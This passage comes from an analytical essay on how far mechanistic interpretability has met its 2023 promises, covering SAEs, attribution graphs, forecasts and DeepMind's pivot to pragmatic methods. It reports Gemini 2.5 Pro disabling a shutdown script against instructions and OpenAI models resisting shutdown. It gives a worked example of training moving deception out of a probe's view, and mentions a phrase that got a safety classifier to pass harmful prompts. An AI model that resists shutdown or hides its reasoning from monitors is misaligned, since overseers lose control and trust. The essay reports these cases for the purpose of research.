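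The gain is less certain than it looks. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with that average and that split across 13 concepts, the ordinary standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain is therefore at most about three standard errors, which is still respectable for a study of four people. The study also had no control for the humans, though it had one for the early version of AlphaZero. A group who studied random AlphaZero positions might have improved as much by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves, and nobody checked whether the grandmasters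 won more games afterwards.

Casper, who had spent a year and a half asking for useful results, described the grandmaster study in 2024 as perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far. It counts against Segerie, though less directly than it first seems. The grandmasters learned by studying moves, as his Go players do. Interpretability was used to choose those moves, but the study had no control group to test whether that choice mattered.

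### Medical markers found inside models

The company Prima Mente built a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The classifier runs on top of Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks on it. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, worked out what the classifier relied on. They expected it to be methylation, a chemical mark that earlier work had linked to the disease. Probes showed that Pleiades represents both methylation and fragment length, but a probe can't show which one the classifier uses. So the researchers trained an SAE and estimated how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine tracked fragment length.

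They then dropped the large model and fitted a logistic regression to simple measurements of fragment length. They trained it on 81 people and tested it on an independent group of 25.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the independent group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

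The intervals overlap so much that a larger study could reverse the order. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Its classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which Goodfire takes as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that fails on data from other sources would score the same. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, so the idea could have come without Pleiades, but the SAE provided a reason to try it first.

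A much larger study comes from Stanford. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used data on 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They ran the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results through three existing models, trained an SAE on each model's activations, and obtained 4,285 latents. They tested every latent against 141 diseases that patients might develop one to four years later, 604,185 pairs in all. With that many tests some associations will look strong by chance, so they divided the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests:

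0.05 / 604,185 ≈ 0.00000008

At this threshold, 4,463 associations involving 397 latents remained. In two other groups of patients, 69 and 74 percent of the associations reappeared. At a hospital in another state, which did not have enough laboratory data for the full test, the figure was 55 percent for the scans and reports.

Most of what Holland and colleagues describe is rediscovery. For example, a latent for cirrhosis predicts liver cancer, as liver specialists would expect. Such results are reassuring about the method but add nothing to medical knowledge. A more interesting finding is that radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the risky features found in the scans. The team also had an AI agent collect published risk markers from 342,647 papers and compared the ten best for each disease with the ten best latents. The latents' associations held up in new patients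 65 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the published markers, and were stronger. A typical latent was associated with a 31 percent increase in the odds of disease per standard deviation, and a typical published marker with a 16 percent increase. The choice of diseases favoured the latents, because the team had picked the 141 that the same models' activations predicted best.

Neither medical study has established a new fact about disease. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) explains why studying a model's internals could not do so alone: the model may reach its answers by a different route from the process that produced its data. The paper therefore treats a mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis about the world that must be tested against independent evidence. Such evidence is easy to get in chess, where anyone can play the moves out, but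 takes years to gather in medicine.

Segerie called interpretability "mostly useless for discovering facts about the world". This was fair in August 2023 but is now too strong. Discovery tasks also suit SAEs better than the classification tests on which other methods outperformed them, because no one can label examples of a marker no one has thought of.

### Foresight about models

As an example of a prediction about future systems, Nanda cited the sudden appearance of induction heads during training, which suggested that models can gain abilities quickly. Segerie replied that the model's behaviour had already shown this. Researchers had tracked its loss throughout training and tested whether it could copy a random series of tokens, which it couldn't do at first but later could. Examining the model's internals showed only that induction heads formed at the same time.

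AlphaZero fits the same pattern. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the time many human concepts became readable from its activations. To serve as a warning, the internal change would have to come clearly before the change in play.

The closest example of foresight is Anthropic's work on biological weapons, where researchers used the latents behind a classifier's decisions to find a phrase about formatting that made it pass nearly any harmful prompt. They inferred the failure from the classifier's internals and then confirmed it. But this was a small, existing classifier, whereas Nanda's theory concerns models that nobody has trained yet. A test of the theory would be to publish a forecast based on the internals of small models, such as that some ability will emerge at a certain size, before anyone trains the larger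 model. So far, this half of Segerie's claim holds.

### Attribution graphs and the labour of explanation

Casper predicted that work on large networks would need a lot of automation, because people can't keep guessing mechanisms by hand. The most ambitious attempt since then to explain a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

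The researchers' attribution graph traces how the model gets from one prompt to one answer. It works on a substitute for the model. In each layer, some components process every token separately, and others move information between tokens. The researchers trained a relative of the SAE to imitate the first kind, using 30 million features that are easier to read. They kept the original model's way of moving information between tokens and added error terms, which no one can interpret, to account for the remaining differences from the original. Software then calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and removes the weak links. A person reads what is left and groups related features by hand.

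For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer route, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with ones for California, and the model produced "Sacramento".

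Such checks matter because the graph describes the substitute and may be wrong about Claude. Some also provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the way they carry out an intervention guarantees that its effects on the model's earlier layers match the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the final answer.

Researchers can also find things in the graphs that they did not expect. When Claude wrote rhyming verse, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", active at the line break before the second line. They had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. Changing these features affected how the line ended only when the change was made at the line break. They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

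All of this covers a small part of what Claude does. The researchers say they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a fraction of the mechanisms involved. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, so the figure is not comparable with the percentages Greenblatt and Nanda argued over in 2023. Reporting it does answer one of Casper's complaints, that researchers show their best cases without saying how many others they tried.

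The labour is a bigger problem. Anthropic estimated that each prompt takes a few hours of human effort, even when it is only tens of words long, and suggested that longer texts might require help from AI. If 30 words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of thought, which a model can write in minutes, would take 300 hours to analyse.

Whether this confirms Casper's forecast depends on what counts as generating a hypothesis. People used to propose a circuit and then test it. With attribution graphs, software proposes candidate paths from the model's weights, and people interpret and test them. Filan had suggested in 2023 that having the weights ought to make the problem easier than writing a program from scratch, and in this case it did. But each graph explains the model's output on only one prompt, so someone still has to work out whether the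 same mechanism handles other prompts, which is closer to the problem Casper thought was so hard.

Researchers have automated other parts of the work more completely. Language models routinely write the descriptions of latents. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes an autonomous system that screened 141 hypotheses about how biology models arrange information internally. It compared each with what chance would produce and repeated the tests on three kinds of tissue. Screening so many was partly meant to avoid reporting only the successes. But these hypotheses concern the shape of the models' representations, and a pattern in that shape does not yet explain what the models compute.

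Casper correctly predicted that interpretability would need automation. The best analyses of large models depend on software to find candidates, and the human work is already the bottleneck. It is unclear whether automation will be enough. In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator often had useful evidence but failed to follow it up. Automation has also helped competing methods, since agents can question models or edit their prompts without access to activations. Cheap AI labour makes interpretability more practical, but not necessarily better than these alternatives.

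### Training against an interpretability tool

Several of Nanda's theories would use what a tool detects to change the model during training. In the simplest version, developers add the output of a deception probe to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × p(deception)

Training can reduce the second term by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the evidence of deception to a direction the probe doesn't measure. Suppose the probe from the earlier example, with weights (3, 1) and constant −2, detects deception instead of French. An activation vector of (1.2, 0.3) gives a probability of 87 percent. If training moves the vector to (−0.4, 1.2), the probe computes 3 × (−0.4) + 1.2 − 2 = −2, or 12 percent, the same as for a vector of zeros. But the vector still contains the information, and a later layer with weights (−1, 3) would get a strong signal of 4.0 from it.

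Nanda preferred to keep interpretability tools out of training because training on a tool gives the model feedback on how its thoughts look from inside. A model ordinarily gets no such feedback, so even one that is very capable of deception might not know how to disguise its thoughts. He compared this to aliens reading his mind, since he wouldn't know how to hide a deceptive thought from them.

Others in his discussion group thought that a model could evade a mind-reading tool without such training, by learning habits that lead to bad actions and then following them without any deceptive thought. They also thought that steady pressure from the beginning might prevent sophisticated deception, since it presumably develops from crude deception, which can't fool the probe. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* also includes a modest version of the idea, in which the model could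 fool the tool, but doing so is hard enough that honesty is the easier solution for training to find.

Both arguments are plausible, and the best-documented uses of internal signals don't show which is right. Google and Anthropic describe their production probes as filtering traffic without changing the model. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview in training was a form of auditing, and SHIFT edits a finished classifier. An experiment could settle the question by training a model against one probe and then checking for the misbehaviour with new probes and behavioural tests. A falling score on the original probe would not be evidence for either side, since both predict it.

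### Norms, regulation and trust

There is little evidence about the benefits that depend on institutions. The clearest development is that one company, Anthropic, voluntarily publishes internal analyses of its models when it releases them. This isn't yet an industry norm, and outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust.

A regulator who wanted to require such evidence would need to know how often the tools are wrong. *AuditBench* gives some idea for planted flaws, and the AI investigator usually missed the best-hidden ones. A rule could still require companies to report what they found inside a model, as Anthropic does. In Nanda's more ambitious theory, regulators would set stricter standards because the tools could verify that companies met them, but the tests miss too much to be a responsible basis for such standards.

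Segerie thought that public statements on AI risk had already produced more coordination than interpretability probably ever would. He also doubted that interpretability would make the field more humble. Chris Olah had hoped it would, comparing the field to people who have only ever seen bridges made from piles of wood and don't notice the lack of analysis until they see an engineer analyse a structure. Segerie suspected instead that beautiful interpretability papers had attracted people to machine learning who then worked on capabilities. No one seems to have measured either effect.

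### Has the work made models more capable?

Segerie expected interpretability to help capabilities sooner than safety, because developers can measure capability clearly but safety only poorly. He quoted a researcher who had long doubted this danger and knew of only two papers, both from the same laboratory, in which interpretability had led to better language models. But the researcher had begun to worry about the future. Most progress had come from trying out changes to a model's design and keeping what worked. As models become more expensive, so does this trial and error, and developers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

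The best later candidate is LoReFT, the fine-tuning method that beat LoRA in *AxBench*. It grew out of interpretability experiments that swap activations between inputs, and developers can use it to teach a model almost anything. When someone suggested this family of methods to Casper in 2024 as an example of useful interpretability, he was only half persuaded, because the research had contributed the general idea more than any specific discovery about a model. The same reservation applies to using LoReFT as an example of harm.

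Other gains are commercial. Cheaper monitoring lowers the cost of selling a powerful model, and Glyph gets more out of medical models without retraining them. Neither makes the model itself more capable. Segerie claimed that interpretability was already helping capabilities, citing the architectures that drew on induction heads, and that it could lead to major advances. LoReFT adds some loose support for the first claim, but the major advances have not visibly come.

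He also predicted that useful tools would be too dangerous to publish, but developers have not acted as if they agreed. Anthropic (2025) released its code for attribution graphs that May, for use on open-weight models, and Holland and colleagues released theirs. Casper thought the tools would on balance favour defenders, because using them to remove an ability should be easier than using them to add one. The attempts to remove biological knowledge with SAEs suggest neither is easy yet.

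### How many theories failed?

By the table's standards, 8 of the 20 benefits have partly appeared, 3 have not, and 9 can't be judged. The claim that "most of the theories failed" is therefore true only if those 9 count as failures. Whether it is true also depends on how one divides the list, which Nanda said he could have made much shorter.

| Way of counting | Benefits that have partly appeared |
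|---|---|
| Nanda's twenty entries | 8 of 20 |
| The same, with the four auditing entries merged into one | 5 of 17 |
| The five groups that the entries fall into | 4 of 5 |

The auditing entries overlap so much that they all earn a "partly" on much the same evidence. Merging them makes the record look worse, while judging whole groups makes it look better, because a group needs only one success to count. Only the group about training has none. *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise for a workshop in the summer of 2023, was inspired by Nanda's list but divided the possible benefits differently, and a count based on that division would give another result.

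Even a single entry may need to be split. A reader of Nanda's list was surprised that it left out the chance to speed up all the sciences by extracting what models have learned. Nanda replied that he would put this under number 15, and that the difference might only be wording. But number 15 as he wrote it is a way to avoid deploying AI agents, by having people learn how the model does the work and then do it themselves. The reader's version has begun to appear in chess and, tentatively, in medicine, but Nanda's has not, since developers who study their models' internals still deploy them. His discussion group had rated the entry third from the bottom.

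## Forecasts with probabilities, and researchers who changed their minds

The skeptics' claims of 2023 had no deadlines and almost no probabilities. In 2024, Casper published eighteen numerical forecasts about SAEs. They predate the main comparisons of SAEs with linear probes and prompts, so they show what a leading critic expected before the results were known. In 2025, several researchers who had worked on SAEs came to agree with much of what he had been saying.

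### Ten forecasts about one paper

On 5 May 2024 Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on SAEs might do and gave each a probability. The paper, published later that month, described an SAE that Anthropic had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its best-known latent represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. Casper judged that the first three things on his list had happened and the other seven had not. The list's full wording is in the play-money Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

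| What the paper might do | Probability | Happened? | Paper's points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the texts that activate a latent look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change the model's behaviour by altering hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Demonstrate a useful type of task on a hand-picked case | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its latents and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
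| Show that a model loses unforeseen abilities when its activations pass through an SAE | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
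| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not ones suggested by its latents | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

Casper's rule gave the paper 1 − p points for doing something to which he had given probability p, and −p points for not doing it. If oᵢ is 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, both cases come to oᵢ − pᵢ, and the total is

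paper's score = Σ(oᵢ − pᵢ) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The Brier score, a standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy, squares the same differences and averages them:

Brier score = Σ(oᵢ − pᵢ)² / 10 = 0.2226 / 10 ≈ 0.022

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Casper was therefore very accurate about a paper that disappointed him. The paper's score reflects the direction of his errors, while his Brier score reflects their size. He gave each of the last seven items a small chance, and none of them came true. Together those chances took a full point off the paper's score, but each added little to his Brier score. A harsher critic who gave those seven items no chance would have had a Brier score of 0.004, and the paper would have scored +0.26.

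The result was also unremarkable given Casper's probabilities. If the ten events were independent, there was a 33 percent chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the combination that occurred was the most likely one. The total would typically vary by about one event by chance.

The paper's score also depends on how Casper graded the item about fixing a harmful behaviour. His list said that such a fix would have to compete with screening the training data "in order to be useful", but when he graded the paper he treated competitiveness as part of the forecast. If he had counted Anthropic's steering demonstrations as a fix, the paper's score would have been +0.26 and his Brier score 0.072. When a reader asked whether those demonstrations weren't practical, Casper replied that a fair test would choose a set of edits in advance and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. His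 reply is a better argument than the score of −0.74 because it identifies what the paper left out.

Casper also wrote that he was beginning to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", meaning that its interpretability research served its reputation more than safety. He mentioned a policy memo that treated the problem of black-box models as solved. A reader objected that Anthropic's researchers had always said otherwise. Casper called the objection basically fair, though he thought sweeping claims in their papers contributed to the misunderstanding.

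### A more hopeful critic

By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful about the field. He sorted interpretability research aimed at safety into five tiers of rigour.

| Tier | What researchers do | Casper's view in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Declare that they have interpreted a model | Common, and not good science by itself |
| 2. Basic science | Confirm a prediction, usually a simple one, that follows from their interpretation | Real science, but no evidence of usefulness |
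| 3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations | Do a useful type of task on a toy or hand-picked case | Solid recent work, including SHIFT |
| 4. Useful engineering | Show that their tool is better than other methods for a useful task, or can compete with them | Barely reached, by the study of grandmasters |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps capabilities | Not reached |

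"Streetlight" refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Golden Gate Claude belongs in the streetlight tier because Anthropic started from a latent it had found rather than from a fault, as an engineer would. Casper thought only the highest tier would justify the field on safety grounds. He wondered whether he should have worried less about interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded.

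He then made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In each case the SAE had to compete with suitable baselines.

| What the next paper would do competitively | Probability |
|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 60% |
| Find new inputs that exploit the model | 20% |
| Detect anomalies | 20% |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the training data convincingly did not contain | 15% |
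| Fine-tune the model through its latents | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits | 15% |
| Attack the model through its latents, or train it to withstand such attacks | 10% |
| Make the model robust against harmful behaviours absent from the training data | 10% |

In May he had put the chance of fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data at 25 percent. In October he put it at 60 percent, with competitiveness as an explicit condition. The October list covers three companies instead of one, which might explain some of the increase.

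Rohin Shah, who worked with DeepMind's interpretability team, objected to using the next paper as the deadline. He wrote that if the team got good results on any one of the eight items, it would probably publish a paper about that item alone. The next paper could also report negative results or a use that Casper had not listed. Shah therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100 percent, and recommended asking what would happen by a fixed date. Casper's probabilities add up to 165 percent, which means he expected a single paper to achieve 1.65 of the items on average. He replied that this didn't seem too crazy, but promised not to complain much about a paper that did one thing very well.

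Shah's objection is sound. Under Casper's scoring rule, a paper that achieved only the most likely item would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as low as the score of the paper he had found disappointing in May. The rule would penalise researchers for splitting their work into several papers.

### Was the skeptic too optimistic?

The closest test of Casper's 60 percent forecast came when Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons with SAEs. Their method damaged the model's other knowledge more than the fine-tuning baseline did, so it didn't meet Casper's condition. One failure is weak evidence against a forecast that allowed a 40 percent chance of failure, but the probability he gave in his other bet also looks too high.

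Nanda had posted a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. When Casper wrote in October, the forecast was 63 percent. He called this surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher number. He also praised the question's rules, saying they described a result that would be impressive and game-changing.

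No such result arrived in the following year. The best candidate with a clear comparison was the work on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which Smith and colleagues described as niche or contrived. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, mentions a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, though the SAE did worse on English-only data. A lenient judge could count either as beating a baseline, but by the standard Casper praised, he was too optimistic.

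This limits how much credit he deserves for foresight. In 2023 he warned that mechanistic tools might not compete well with other methods, and later comparisons fit that warning. But when he had a chance to bet on it in 2024, he bet against it. His optimism also makes it hard to argue that the skeptics would have dismissed any result.

Traders on the Manifold market bet on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of Casper's ten original items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet or better. According to Manifold's page, the market resolved NO on 2 June. This is weak evidence about SAEs. Researchers had already accomplished three items, so the market would have resolved NO even if they had managed four of the remaining seven. Only 18 people traded. The market's creator wrote that he presumed the eight accomplishments had not occurred and gave people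 a short time to argue otherwise, so nobody seems to have checked the items one by one.

### Why DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority

DeepMind's interpretability team had more at stake than Casper, having spent much of 2024 on SAEs and released Gemma Scope for others to use. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. They found their own results on detecting harmful intent disheartening, but wrote that these would not have been enough on their own to change the team's direction. Other groups had also reported failures at probing, steering and unlearning.

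The team also worried about defects in the SAEs themselves. One is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate when a more specific latent covers the case. For example, a latent for animals might not activate on dogs if a separate latent represents dogs. Another defect is that a latent's weak activations often don't seem to mean anything. The team had hoped latents would match a set of true concepts inside the model, but now doubted that such a set exists.

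Smith and colleagues thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would. They speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in them. But they expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures. They wanted researchers to study why SAEs fail at practical tasks instead of continuing to improve reconstruction scores. This position is milder than Segerie's because it concerns only how much effort one tool deserves. The team moved to other interpretability projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that others had trained to deceive.

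The people who had tested SAE probes on 113 datasets were also cautious. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they distanced themselves from the belief that current SAEs are great and argued that without measurable improvement on a useful real-world task, it isn't clear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models.

Marks thought DeepMind had drawn too narrow a conclusion from the probing results. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into readable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better. The experiment also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that assumption is wrong, the failure shows a limit of interpretability, not a defect in SAEs. He also thought that whenever an obvious method from outside interpretability works better, people should conclude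 that they need interpretability less often than they had believed.

A supporter of interpretability was therefore asking for a broader change of mind than DeepMind had announced. A member of DeepMind's team replied that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. Losing narrowly to linear probes would have been acceptable, but losing by so much suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another participant had already become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and moved to evaluations and simpler uses of a model's internals.

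### From reverse-engineering to pragmatism

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a larger change that Google DeepMind's team had made over the past year. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models that tracks progress on that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

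Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its recognition of tests, which raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 percent. The direction that worked best came from the difference in activations between just two contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although DeepMind's researchers would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this kind of steering easier. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said much more bluntly that the ambition of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

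The example is better evidence for simple methods than for starting from a task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several directions stopped it from mentioning tests but did not change its behaviour, so the researchers had to keep exploring. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. DeepMind's researchers attribute his team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

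In a second example, DeepMind investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Palisade, another group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

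Segerie expected people to investigate suspicious behaviour this way. The team's researchers had thought that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that don't. This work led them to think that both can mislead, and that rigour comes from testing hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence.

They gave technical reasons for doubting that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a large model. SAEs leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate, which hides what the disabled component did. Newer models also generate long chains of sampled text and call outside tools, so an explanation of a single pass through the network covers little of what they do.

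The team also widened its scope. It defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to explain its behaviour, but now accepts projects that either use internals or seek to explain behaviour. Monitoring users with a probe qualifies because it uses internals, and reading a chain of thought qualifies because it seeks an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that this scope is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Successes within it don't refute critics who doubted the narrower programme, and some of these successes use methods that those critics recommended. The team credits Casper, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, among others, with making its points earlier.

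Nanda's views changed less abruptly than the announcements suggest. He had already conceded much of the skeptics' case in 2023. He gave up the hope of a deep understanding. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, summarised him as warning that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". In his December talk, Nanda said SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations a researcher had not thought of, but did worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) had drawn the same distinction in June, in response to the pessimism that followed their failures at probing and steering.

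### In defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presented as his personal opinion. He compared questioning a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may still draw the wrong conclusion. He likened interpretability to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state and exposes mistaken assumptions all at once. He thought seeing inside the model would matter most for questions such as whether it is scheming, where different explanations predict the same behaviour.

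His other argument was that advanced AI will probably differ a great deal from present models, and that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. DeepMind's answer is that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, so methods tested on today's models are a reasonable bet. The disagreement depends partly on how similar future systems will be to current ones, which neither side can check yet.

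Gao also rejected the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with what an explanation predicts, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance drops. By the strictest such measures, he wrote, every existing technique scores zero. He took this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve, but a critic could conclude that it hasn't begun to make progress, so Gao's best evidence is progress on weaker measures.

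The 2022 circuit that completes a sentence with "Mary" used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out whole layers of the network. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it used new models that it had trained to have few connections, while the 2022 study explained an existing model. Gao guessed that the techniques could extend to existing models. He hoped for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as a step towards larger ones.

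A reader asked what full understanding would mean, since nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the goal is only a more reliable answer than other methods can give, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another reader defended the programme, arguing that any warning sign loses its value when developers optimise against it, because the model learns to hide it. A deep understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. This reader thought "promising" should mean that research could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

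*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post, criticised the new approach more sharply. It argues that researchers who work with internals must put in a lot of effort and still compete with methods that don't require it, so their research survives only if it beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The post's example is natural-language autoencoders: nobody can trace which part of an activation produced one of their descriptions, and the description may be invented. Karvonen and colleagues' results support this example, since the descriptions almost never identified what had caused a model's behaviour. But the post's argument doesn't help a developer who has to choose a tool today, because the extra effort matters to that developer, and a comparison that ignored it would be unfair to the simpler method.

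Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, is partly a skeptic and partly a defender of interpretability. In 2024 he argued to Casper that some fine-tuning methods inspired by interpretability already counted as useful engineering, and DeepMind lists him among those who made the pragmatic case first. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on his website, describes two conceptual problems with SAEs. SAEs lose information because they have to be sparse, and even an SAE that lost nothing would not have a unique set of features. Both problems matter much more if SAEs are supposed to reveal a model's true concepts than if an investigator only wants suggestions to test by other means.

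### How much the testimony is worth

Researchers who change their minds know things outsiders don't, such as how much effort went into a method and which failures nobody wrote up. DeepMind's team had a stake in SAEs and no obvious reason to belittle its own work, so its admission is stronger evidence than the same statement from a long-standing critic.

The team's change of direction shouldn't count as evidence beyond the experiments that caused it. Two of the team's members also co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, and Conmy helped write the paper on removing knowledge. Of the negative results that most influenced the team, only the one on steering came from a group that included none of its members. Such overlaps are common because the field is small. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda with many authors, was co-written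 by Casper, a critic; Nanda and Conmy, two of the people who changed direction; and Lindsey, a leading practitioner at Anthropic.

People's employers and current projects may also influence their judgements. DeepMind's researchers anticipated and denied the suspicion that they had changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and pointed out that people outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. Gao was defending a programme that his own team was pursuing. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools needed to understand advanced AI, and the company's business depends on that being true. These interests are a reason to give more weight to their experiments than to their confidence, though they don't make their arguments wrong.

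Enthusiasm for SAEs also rose and fell quickly. Wiblin describes enormous hype as the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In the post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an interpretability researcher writes that SAEs had not helped his own work at all, but that he had "avoided disappointment" because he ignored the excitement of 2024. Disappointment, like Casper's score for Anthropic's paper, depends on how far a result is from what someone had hoped for. People who had expected SAEs to list everything in a model had more to revise than Marks, who had always treated them as a way of clustering activations.

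The testimony is most convincing where people with opposite plans agree. Gao wants to continue reverse-engineering and DeepMind's team has stopped, but both say no existing technique comes close to explaining a whole network. They disagree about whether more years of work would change that, and their experience so far gives neither much basis for a confident forecast.
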